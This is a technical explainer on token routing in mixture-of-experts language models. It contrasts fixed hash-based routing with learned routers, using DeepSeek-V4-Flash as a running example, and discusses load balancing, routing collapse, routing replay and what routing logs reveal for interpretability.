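# Fixed and learned token routing in mixture-of-experts language models, and what each means for interpretability

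## How a mixture-of-experts layer processes a token

A mixture-of-experts language model sends each token of text (a word or a fragment of one) through only a small part of its network. In an ordinary model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This limits the computation each token needs, because the model can hold far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses on any one token. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to early modular learning systems. It dates the move to very large scale to 2020, with GShard, a multilingual model with 600 billion parameters.

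Some routers choose experts based only on the token's identity, while others use what the model has computed about the token so far. This difference matters for interpretability because a choice based only on the token's identity cannot reflect anything the model has computed from context.

### From text to hidden state

The word "bank" appears in both "She sat on the river bank" and "She owed money to the bank". Before the network computes anything, a program called a tokenizer cuts each sentence into tokens and replaces each token with an integer, its token ID. The ID only identifies the token, so neighbouring IDs need not belong to related words. The running example here is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives its vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens.

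The model uses the ID to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, which is a vector of 4,096 numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both occurrences of "bank" have the same ID, so at this point they also have the same vector.

The vector then passes through this model's 43 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. After the first attention step, the two "bank" vectors differ because one has drawn on "river" and the other on "money". A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and the values in it are called activations.

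Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for this running sum and treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ computes

$$u^l = h^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(h^{l-1}), \qquad h^l = u^l + \text{FFN}^l(u^l)$$

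where $h^0$ is the embedding. Unrolling this, the hidden state at any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have written so far. One consequence is easy to miss. The embedding remains a term in the sum all the way up, so unless some layer cancels it, a router that reads the hidden state at layer 20 can still read the token's identity there, along with the context.

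Describing the residual stream as a plain sum is a simplification for DeepSeek-V4. Its residual stream is four times as wide as the hidden state, and the model mixes the strands between layers. The attention and expert layers still receive a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary that it comes next. Perplexity measures how poor these predictions are. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lower is better, and a model that split its probability evenly among 25 tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 25. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

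### One feed-forward network becomes many

A basic feed-forward network is two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them: $\text{FFN}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. A mixture-of-experts layer puts $N$ such networks, $E_1$ to $E_N$, in the place of the one. Write $h$ for the hidden state that arrives from attention. The layer's output is then

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

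and the model adds $y$ to the residual stream, as it would with the output of an ordinary feed-forward network. $S$ is the selection, the set of experts chosen for this token at this layer. The number $g_i$ is the gate weight, by which the layer multiplies the output of expert $i$ before adding the outputs together. Experts outside $S$ do not run at all.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) uses this form. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum over all $N$ experts in which most of the gate weights are zero. The output is the same, but the second form includes the selection of experts in the weights, and selection and weighting are worth separating for questions about interpretability.

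### Selection and gate weight

Selection determines which experts run, and the gate weights determine how much each one contributes to the output. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token, and the router scores them 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The layer selects experts 1 and 2. Under the rule that both Dai and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues give, the gate weights are the scores themselves, 0.50 and 0.30. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that rescales the weights after selection so that they add up to one, which here gives 0.625 and 0.375. Rescaling changes the layer's output even though the same experts run.

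Large models in use today also deliberately separate the choice of experts from the weighting of their outputs. On its own, a learned router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so designers add load balancing, meaning any method that keeps the experts' shares of tokens roughly equal. DeepSeek-V4 relies mainly on a method from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which adds a bias to each expert's score when the router ranks the experts, but not when it weights their outputs.

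Suppose expert 3 in the toy layer has received too few tokens and now carries a bias of 0.20. The bias raises its ranking score from 0.15 to 0.35, so it overtakes expert 2 and is selected. Its output is still weighted by its original score of 0.15. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) draws this distinction between selection and weighting in its account of the method. A record of which experts ran would list experts 1 and 3, but it would not show that expert 1 counted more than three times as much as expert 3, or that expert 3 was selected partly to even out the load.

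Besides affecting the selection and the gate weights, the hidden state $h$ can affect the output through the experts, which take it as input however the router chose them. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer in which $h$ affects the output only through the experts. The token's identity alone picks a single expert, and there is no gate weight. Both occurrences of "bank" go to the same expert but produce different results because their hidden states differ. Saying that routing ignores the activations therefore describes only the selection $S$. The output $y$ still depends on $h$, and the gate weights $g_i$ may too, since a designer can fix the selection in advance and still compute the weights from the hidden state.

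This report covers two methods of selecting experts. In fixed routing, the model looks up the experts for the token ID in a table that its designers filled in before training. In learned routing, the model multiplies the hidden state by a trained scoring matrix and takes the experts with the highest scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses fixed routing in its first three layers and learned routing in the other 40.

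### Shared experts and the two parameter counts

Some experts bypass the router altogether. Dai and colleagues argued that tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, so several experts end up storing their own copies of it. Their remedy, for which they credit an earlier design by Rajbhandari and colleagues, is to set aside a few shared experts that process every token:

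$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{K_s} E^{\text{shared}}_j(h) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here $K_s$ is the number of shared experts, which have no gate weight. The experts in the second sum are the routed experts. If the design works as intended, the shared experts do much of the processing common to all tokens, and a record of routing decisions does not show that processing.

Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which the router selects six per token. There are about 369 billion possible selections in a single layer. Dai and colleagues proposed splitting experts into smaller experts and using more of them at a time to allow this kind of variety. In their example, choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows over four billion for the same amount of computation.

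A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes because it doesn't use most of its experts for any given token. Total parameters are all the parameters the model stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active parameters, so it uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token.

The published dimensions show that nearly all of DeepSeek's parameters are in its experts. Each expert is a gated feed-forward network with three matrices instead of two. Each matrix is 4,096 by 2,048, so one expert has about 25 million parameters, and 257 experts in each of 43 layers have roughly 278 billion in total. Across all layers, the seven experts that run in each one account for about 7.6 billion of the active parameters. Most of the other active parameters are in attention and the embedding tables.

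Experiments by Roller and colleagues suggest that adding parameters used for only some tokens improves a model, but less than adding parameters used for every token. They trained several models on Reddit discussions. An ordinary transformer with 222 million parameters reached a perplexity of 24.90. Replacing one of its feed-forward networks with 64 experts, one of which ran for each token, raised the total to 751 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 23.16, with about the same amount of computation. A deeper ordinary transformer with 755 million parameters reached 22.72, but used more computation. These models are small by present standards, so the exact gaps may not carry over to DeepSeek's.

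### What interpretability researchers look for

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations. Its basic unit is the feature, a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input, such as being in Korean. The further a hidden state extends along that direction, the more active the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature more loosely, as any geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it, because straight directions do not fit every known case.

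Many neurons (the individual internal units of a feed-forward network) are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input instead of standing for one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions by letting the features overlap. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis. Superposition cannot be the only cause, because Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained in a way that rules it out.

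Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to recover features from overlapping activations. This second network is trained to rewrite a hidden state (or another set of activations) as a short list of active features from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Bricken and colleagues trained one on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and obtained 4,096 features, most of them much easier to describe than the neurons. They left open whether a model is really made of such features or the list is just a convenient description after the fact.

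This machinery exists because activations are continuous and unlabeled. Each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state can shift slightly whenever the input changes, and none has an agreed meaning. A selection, by contrast, is a short list of whole numbers that is the same on every reading and needs no second network to extract it. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a token's route, the sequence of selections it receives across the layers, consists of 258 expert numbers (six in each of 43 layers), which anyone who runs the published model can log.

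The log also shows that the other 250 routed experts contributed nothing at that position in that layer. Such exact statements are rare in this field, and very few can be made about an ordinary transformer. Somewhat more can be made about DeepSeek-V4, because part of its attention also uses only selected stretches of earlier text.

Such logs can look easy to interpret. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) includes a table showing how the first layer of a model that uses two experts per token routes a sentence about a film release. The word "film" goes mainly to an expert that handles film and movie words, with a gate weight of 0.95. "Was" and "received" share a pair of experts, and "in" splits evenly between two experts for prepositions. A lookup table based on each word alone could have produced the same assignments,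 so the example doesn't show whether the router used any context.

Researchers also disagree about whether an expert is the right unit to label. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) presents experts as coherent units that plain language can describe, whereas Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features, much as a polysemantic neuron does. Some of the log is also redundant. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the token ID determines the first 18 of those 258 numbers, so anyone with the table could write them down before the model runs.

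## Fixed routing: choosing experts by token ID

Those 18 numbers come from hash layers, a design that Roller and colleagues introduced in 2021. Other mixture-of-experts language models of the time used learned routing. If $x_t$ is the token ID at position $t$ in the text and $h_t$ is the hidden state that reaches the layer there, a hash layer computes

$$h_t^{\text{out}} = \text{FFN}_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(h_t)$$

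The token ID appears only in the subscript, and the hidden state only as the expert's input.

A hash function sorts items into a fixed number of buckets. Here the items are token IDs and the buckets are experts. The function is usually a table with one row per token ID. In their experiments on Reddit discussions, Roller and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens and mostly 64 experts, or about 125 token IDs per expert.

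A learned router has to train alongside its experts, so it keeps changing which tokens an expert receives while that expert is learning to process them. Roller and colleagues argued that this can make training difficult. With a table, each expert receives the same token IDs throughout training. The main advantage of a table is that designers have no router to train and no load-balancing term to tune. It also makes the model slightly smaller, since the learned router that Roller and colleagues used for comparison, from the Switch Transformer, added 65,600 parameters to a model of 751 million.

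### How to fill the table

The simplest method is the random hash, which assigns each token ID to a random expert once, before training. Its drawback is uneven load, because some tokens are far more common than others. An expert assigned "the" and "of" processes many more tokens than one assigned only rare words.

Balanced assignment corrects for this. Roller and colleagues took the token frequencies in the training data and went through the tokens from the most to the least frequent, giving each one to the expert with the smallest load so far. Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and six tokens that make up 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the text:

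| Token | Frequency | Goes to | Load of A | Load of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | A | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | B | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.10 | B | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.10 | A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.05 | B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each expert gets half the traffic, although A serves two tokens and B serves four. Only four of the 64 ways to assign six tokens to two experts split the traffic evenly, so a random table has a one in sixteen chance of doing so.

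Real vocabularies don't split as evenly, because a table must send every occurrence of a token to the same expert. With four experts instead of two, an equal share would be 0.25, but token 1 alone accounts for 0.40. The same procedure then gives loads of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, and no other table can reduce the largest load.

This problem is unavoidable at scale because word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on. If the 8,008 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common would make up about 10% of the text, and each of the six most common would exceed one expert's fair share, which is about 1.6% with 64 experts. Roller and colleagues accordingly found that their balanced table spread the text much more evenly than a random one, but not perfectly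 evenly. Models using the two tables predicted text about equally well, so balance helps mainly by spreading the work across processors.

They also tried tables based on similarity between tokens. They took the embeddings from an ordinary transformer they had already trained and grouped them with k-means clustering, which gathers nearby vectors around a chosen number of centres. In the clustered hash, each expert gets one centre, and each token goes to the expert with the nearest centre. The names of the weekdays would probably share an expert. The dispersed hash uses the same clusters but spreads each cluster's tokens evenly over all the experts, so the weekdays would go to different experts.

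Clustering similar tokens in the same expert could help if they need similar processing. But similar tokens are also the hardest to tell apart, so dispersing them across experts with separate parameters may help the model make fine distinctions. The dispersed hash did about as well as the random one and the clustered hash did worse, which fits the argument for dispersing.

The clustered table's experts are the easiest to label because each serves tokens that have something in common, but the model using that table predicted text less well than those using the other three. Under a random table, each expert serves about 125 tokens that may have nothing else in common.

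The clustered table also contains learned information, since its clusters come from a trained model. It still counts as fixed routing because training the new model never changes the table.

### Hashing other parts of the text

The lookup doesn't have to use the current token. Roller and colleagues tried several alternatives, partly to find out which information is useful for routing. The word "bank" in "She sat on the river bank by the water" can illustrate these alternatives if we treat each word as one token.

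The bigram hash chooses an expert from the previous and current tokens together, here "river" and "bank". It can therefore send "bank" to one expert after "river" and to another after "the". Fixed routing can respond to context in this way without using a hidden state, as long as the context is present in the token IDs. But the bigram hash has to assign many more items to experts, since a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens allows about 64 million pairs, or a million per expert. The previous-token hash uses only "river". Both hashes predicted text less well than a table indexed by the current token.

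The position hash chooses an expert using only the token's place in the sequence. Roller and colleagues included it as a sanity check, since a word's position reveals little about the word. It did not improve on a model without experts.

The oracle hash chooses the expert for "bank" from the next token, "by", which is the token the model is supposed to predict. It can't be used to generate text, because the next token isn't known yet, but it shows how much information a routing decision can carry. With 64 experts, knowing which one ran narrows the next token from 8,008 candidates to about 125, and each expert can learn to predict only its own candidates. Perplexity fell to about 2. A more realistic version, the predicted-token hash, uses a separate trained transformer to predict the next token and chooses the expert from that prediction. It did no better than the model without experts.

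### MultiHash

With a single hash, tokens assigned to the same expert share all of its parameters. MultiHash, also from Roller and colleagues, reduces this overlap by splitting each expert into pieces and choosing each piece with a separate hash function.

An ordinary expert in their design is a basic feed-forward network. Its first matrix, $A$, turns $d$ numbers into $D$, and its second, $B$, turns them back into $d$. The function between them, relu, replaces negative values with zero. MultiHash uses $N$ hash functions and splits each matrix into $N$ segments. For a given token, hash function $m$ returns an expert number $k_m$, and the layer takes segment $m$ from that expert:

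$$v = \text{relu}\big([A_{k_1}(h), \dots, A_{k_N}(h)]\big), \qquad \text{FFN}_{\text{MH}}(h) = [B_{k_1}(v), \dots, B_{k_N}(v)]$$

The square brackets mean that the layer joins the pieces end to end. In the Reddit models, $d$ was 1,024 and $D$ was 4,096, so with two hashes each $A$ segment produces 2,048 numbers and each $B$ segment produces 512. Every $B$ segment takes the whole of $v$ as input, so segments from different experts interact. The number of parameters and the amount of computation per token do not change.

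Using several hashes makes two tokens less likely to share all their parameters. With 32 experts, the chance for two given tokens is 1 in 32 under one random hash and 1 in 1,024 under two independent hashes. Eight hashes allow about a trillion combinations for a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens. Predictions with 32 experts improved at each step from one hash to eight. With several hashes, however, an expert's number no longer identifies a network that runs as a unit, so explaining such a layer would require studying segments and their combinations.

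### Hash layers in DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* credits Roller and colleagues for its hash layers. The first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 384 routed experts per layer, are hash layers, as they are in the smaller Flash. In both models, they replace the ordinary feed-forward networks in the early layers of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3. According to an outside comparison headed *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-V3 had three of those ordinary layers.

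The lookup table is called tid2eid, for "token ID to expert ID". Each row lists six experts instead of one. The default configuration for Flash sets the vocabulary at 129,280 IDs, so one table holds 775,680 expert numbers, and each of the 256 experts appears in about 3,030 rows on average.

DeepSeek also departs from the 2021 design by keeping a trained gate. Its technical report explains only how a hash layer selects experts, so the evidence for the gate comes from documentation for software that runs the model. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.model*, a documentation page that draws on DeepSeek's official inference code, describes a non-trainable table that fixes the selection for each token ID and a gate that still determines how much weight each selected expert gets. The *DeepSeek-V4* page in the documentation for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running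 published models, also describes a frozen lookup that selects the experts and learned scores that weight them.

The documentation of FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for graphics processors, includes the formula. Write $w_i$ for the gate's trained vector for expert $i$, and $S$ for the six experts in the token's row. Then

$$s_i = \sqrt{\log(1 + e^{w_i \cdot h})}, \qquad g_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

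For simplicity, suppose that the row for "bank" lists only experts 17 and 203. In the sentence about the river, the products $w_i \cdot h$ are 2 for expert 17 and 0 for expert 203, which gives gate weights of about 0.64 and 0.36. In the sentence about money, the products might be 0 and 2, and the weights would swap. If expert 90 had a product of 5 in either sentence, it would still not run, because it is not in the row. A learned router that ranked experts by these products would put it first. The default settings for Flash also multiply the routed experts' weights by 1.5, which doesn't change their proportions.

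Only the experts in the row enter the sum, so a token's prediction error provides no training signal for the gate's scores for other experts. Expert 90's product of 5 comes from training on other tokens and is not evidence of a learned preference for using expert 90 on "bank".

The table applies only to text. NVIDIA also documents a version of the model that accepts images, and that version routes the pieces of an image by score in every layer, including the first three.

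### What DeepSeek leaves unexplained

When DeepSeek introduces the hash layers in its technical report, it calls the hash function "predefined" but does not explain how it filled the tables. They could be random, balanced by token frequency or something else. The software does not show which, because Transformers loads the finished tables from the published weights and NVIDIA's code generates a stand-in when it starts without them.

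How the table assigns experts to token IDs affects load balancing. DeepSeek's learned routers correct uneven loads with an adjustable bias, but in NVIDIA's implementation the routine that updates this bias does nothing in a hash layer, so any balance there has to come from the table. In Flash, each token goes to 6 of 256 experts, so a fair share for one expert is about 2.3% of tokens. Any token ID more common than that overloads all six of its experts, regardless of how the table assigns the other IDs.

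It also affects what a record of the selections can reveal. If DeepSeek filled the rows at random, there is only about a 2% chance that even one pair of the 129,280 IDs shares the same six experts, because there are so many possible sets. The selection in one hash layer would then almost always identify the token, but it would provide no other information.

DeepSeek also does not state in that passage whether the three layers use the same table. The software stores a separate table for each hash layer, so the tables can differ. Anyone who downloads the weights can compare them. If they were identical, tokens that share an expert in one hash layer would share one in all three. In a model with five hash layers of 16 experts each, Roller and colleagues got better predictions with a separate table for each layer than with one shared table. Sharing one table limits tokens to 16 different routes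 through such a model, compared with about a million for five separate tables.

At least one user has edited the tables. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 4E*, a modified copy on Hugging Face, runs four experts per token instead of six and keeps only the first four columns of each table, with no further training. Its model card describes this cut as consistent with the original order. But the order of experts within a row doesn't affect the original model's output, because the gate supplies the weights. Unless DeepSeek happened to sort the rows by importance, the two experts dropped from each row may have mattered as much as the four that remain.

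When DeepSeek introduces the design, it gives no reason for choosing hashing. One possible motive is training stability. Elsewhere in the report, DeepSeek links sudden jumps in training loss to extreme values in the expert layers, and suspects that routing made those values worse. A hash layer selects experts from a fixed table, which extreme activations cannot change, so its selection cannot be part of a feedback loop with them. But this explanation is a guess, because DeepSeek offers two other remedies and does not mention hash layers among them.

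The 2021 experiments don't explain the choice of the first three layers. Roller and colleagues tried a single hash layer at different positions in an 11-layer decoder (the part of their model that generates text). The first position gave the weakest result, although it still matched a learned router placed in a later layer.

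## Learned routing: choosing experts from the hidden state

In the other 40 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a learned router uses the hidden state $h$ to choose experts, so the token "bank" can go to different experts in different sentences.

### From hidden state to selection

The router's trained part is a single matrix, $W_r$, with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives a raw score for each expert, $z = W_r h$. The score $z_i$ is large when $h$ points in the same direction as row $w_i$. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, $W_r$ has 256 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about a million parameters, while the experts in the same layer hold over six billion.

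An activation function then turns the raw scores into positive numbers. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) used softmax, $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which makes the scores add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, gives each expert a separate score between 0 and 1. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports better results with the sigmoid than with softmax, and DeepSeek-V3 used the sigmoid. DeepSeek-V4 replaces it with the square root of softplus, which has no upper limit and is also used in the model's hash layers. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change where it describes it.

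Suppose a layer has four experts, uses two per token and computes raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Expert | Raw score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Square root of softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Top-k selection then keeps the $k$ highest scores. All three functions rise with the raw score, so each gives the same selection here, experts 1 and 2. Many designs then normalise the two scores to add up to one, which gives expert 1 a gate weight of 0.73 under softmax, 0.55 under the sigmoid and 0.56 under DeepSeek's function. The layer then computes the weighted sum of the experts' outputs as usual.

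The activation function starts to affect the selection once designers add a load-balancing bias to the activated scores. Expert 3 would need a bias of about 0.15 to overtake expert 2 under softmax, but about 0.31 under DeepSeek's function.

### Token choice and expert choice

The procedure above is called token choice because each token gets its highest-scoring experts. Expert choice uses the same kind of scores, but each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens that score highest for it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one expert takes "We", "Love", "To" and "Study", and another takes "We", "Love", "Quite" and "Library". The load is even because each expert takes four tokens, and "We" and "Love" get both experts. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) counts this flexibility in the number of experts per token as an advantage because some tokens matter more to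 the task than others.

Expert choice can leak information about later tokens in a model that writes from left to right, because whether an expert selects a token depends on the other tokens available to it, including later ones. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* calculates that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts and an average of two per token, the selections can carry about 50 bits of information per token about what follows, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits. During training, the model could use the selections to predict later tokens, much as it did with the oracle hash, but this information would not be available when generating text. DeepSeek-V4 uses token choice.

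### How a router learns

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's prediction error) responds to a small change in that parameter. Top-k selection has no useful gradient, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the selection switches. In the example, raising expert 3's raw score from 0 to 0.9 leaves experts 1 and 2 selected, but raising it just above 1 replaces expert 2 with expert 3.

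The router learns through the gate weights instead. A small change in $g_i$ changes the layer's output smoothly, so training can work out whether a little more of expert $i$ would have reduced the loss. With sigmoid gates and no normalisation, the gradient for a selected expert's row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot E_i(h)\right) g_i (1 - g_i)\, h$$

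where $L$ is the loss and $y$ is the layer's output. The bracket is a single number, which is negative if more of the expert's output would have reduced the loss. Training moves parameters against the gradient, so in that case $w_i$ moves towards $h$, and otherwise it moves away. Other tokens with similar hidden states will then score higher for the same expert. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *StableMoE*, argue that this is how similar tokens come to share an expert.

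As in DeepSeek's hash layers, unselected experts get no such signal. Softmax over all the experts does shift their scores, but only as a side effect of raising or lowering the selected experts' scores. The layer never computes the unselected experts' outputs, so nothing shows whether one of them would have done better.

For this reason, Fedus and colleagues recount, earlier researchers conjectured that a router needs at least two experts per token so that it can compare them. Switch Transformers showed that one is enough. Its gate weight is the softmax score without further normalisation. If the weight were normalised over the single chosen expert, it would always equal 1 and the router could not learn from it.

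### Collapse onto a few experts

The router learns only from the experts it selects, which creates a feedback loop. Early in training, some experts score slightly higher than others by chance. They receive more tokens and improve faster, which raises their gate weights and brings them still more tokens, while the other experts barely train. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (2024) calls this outcome expert starvation, and other papers call it routing collapse. A collapsed model stores many experts but benefits little from most of them.

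Uneven load also slows the computation when experts run on different processors, because the layer has to wait for the busiest one. Switch Transformers capped the number of tokens each expert could process at the average load times a capacity factor. With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a factor of 1.25, the cap is 20. If the router sends 30 tokens to one expert, ten skip the layer and continue unchanged along the residual stream. Fedus and colleagues report that this typically happened to less than 1% of tokens. For those tokens, a log of the router's choices would list an expert that never processed them, because other tokens in the batch had used up its capacity.

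The older remedy for collapse is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that designers add to the training loss. In Switch Transformers it is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the expert's average softmax score over the batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The fractions come from counting selections, so they have no useful gradient, but the average scores do. The gradient with respect to $P_i$ is $\alpha N f_i$, which means that the penalty pushes hardest against the busiest experts.

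Suppose two experts receive 75% and 25% of the tokens, with average scores of 0.7 and 0.3. Without the factor $\alpha$, the penalty is 1.2, compared with 1 for an even split. The penalty pushes the first expert's score down three times as hard as the second's, and since the scores must add up to one, the first falls and the second rises.

The penalty can worsen predictions by steering a token away from the most suitable expert when that expert is heavily used. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and found that 0.01 balanced the load quickly without interfering with the training loss. However, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* reports that small values allowed collapse while large ones noticeably worsened predictions. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the harm arises when balancing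 works against specialisation. If so, the strength of the penalty may also affect how easily researchers can describe what each expert does.

DeepSeek's main remedy, the bias on each expert's ranking score, needs no gradient at all. After each batch, the training program counts the tokens $c_i$ that each expert received, compares the count with the average $\bar{c}$, and updates the bias:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \cdot \text{sign}(\bar{c} - c_i)$$

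After each batch, an underloaded expert's bias rises by $u$ and an overloaded expert's falls by $u$, which is 0.001 in DeepSeek-V4. At that rate, an expert scoring 0.15 would have to be underloaded for just over 150 batches to overtake one scoring 0.30 whose bias stayed at zero. The new bias applies only from the next batch, because a correction based on the current text would leak information about later tokens, as expert-choice routing does.

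*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* compared the two remedies in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With the auxiliary loss, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72% more than an even share of tokens in the smaller model and 52% more in the larger one. With the bias, the excess was 4% in both. Perplexity improved only slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

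DeepSeek-V4 also keeps a weak auxiliary loss, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a sequence. After training, the biases stay in the model as constants. They do not depend on the hidden state, but they still affect every ranking of the experts.

### Routes that move during training

Even with balancing, the tokens each expert trains on can keep changing during training. Dai and colleagues measured this in BASE Layer, an earlier design that assigns each token to one expert and balances the assignments. In held-out text, 40.9% of tokens changed expert at least once after the first fifth of training, 29.1% after the halfway point, and 15.4% during the last fifth.

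Dai and colleagues argue that switching a token between experts during training wastes training data, because the token updates several experts but only one of them processes it in the finished model. These switches could also mislead anyone who studies experts partway through training, since a description that fits an expert then may not fit it at the end.

Dai and colleagues' own design, StableMoE, fixes each token's expert after the first 6,000 of 60,000 training steps. During those steps, the model uses an ordinary learned router with a balancing penalty, while a much smaller second router learns to predict the first one's choices from the token's ID alone, using a separate embedding of 50 numbers for each ID. They then freeze the second router, which selects the experts for the rest of training and in the finished model, although the gate weight still comes from the hidden state.

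Once frozen, the small router sends each token ID to the same expert wherever it appears, so it amounts to a lookup table. StableMoE therefore closely resembles DeepSeek's hash layers, which also select experts by token ID and weight them by hidden state, although a learned router determined the contents of StableMoE's table. Dai and colleagues also tried small routers that could use context, including one built on a transformer, but the version that used only the token's identity performed best.

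In the smaller of the two model sizes tested, StableMoE had a test perplexity of 18.93, compared with 19.20 to 19.69 for three other mixture-of-experts designs. The position of the experts made a bigger difference. Validation perplexity was 19.28 with the experts in the middle of the network and 22.82 with them at the bottom, hardly better than the 23.02 of a model without experts. This fits Roller and colleagues' result for the first position.

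### Routing replay in reinforcement learning

Changes in routing became a problem again in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often save time by splitting a batch of responses into smaller batches and updating the model after each one. By the second update, the model differs from the one that wrote the responses.

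Common algorithms such as GRPO correct for this by dividing each token's probability under the current model by its probability under the old model. In a mixture-of-experts model, this ratio can jump just because the token went to different experts. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model from Alibaba, changed about 10% of the experts that ran on the same response. The resulting swings in the ratios could prevent training from converging. Their first fix was routing replay, which records the experts that the old model selected and makes the current model use the same ones when computing the ratios.

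The router can select different experts for the same token even when the parameters are identical. Developers usually generate responses with one program and train with another, and the two programs round slightly differently because they add numbers in different orders. This has little effect in an ordinary network, but in a mixture-of-experts model, if two experts nearly tie for the last place in the selection, a rounding difference can swap them and noticeably change the layer's output.

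Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program and then ran the same text through the other. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

A log of learned routes can therefore be reproduced exactly only if the arithmetic can. Someone who runs a published model on different software may get a different route for most tokens, even though most layers select the same experts. Hash layers don't have this problem, because looking up an integer involves no rounding. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek wrote software routines meant to give bit-for-bit identical results in training and in use, which should remove this source of disagreement.

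Ma and colleagues extended replay to cover rounding differences as well. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay or R3, records the selection $S_{\text{rec}}$ while the model is writing the response and reuses it throughout training on that response. The training program computes fresh raw scores and uses them for the gate weights:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S_{\text{rec}}} e^{z_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S_{\text{rec}}$$

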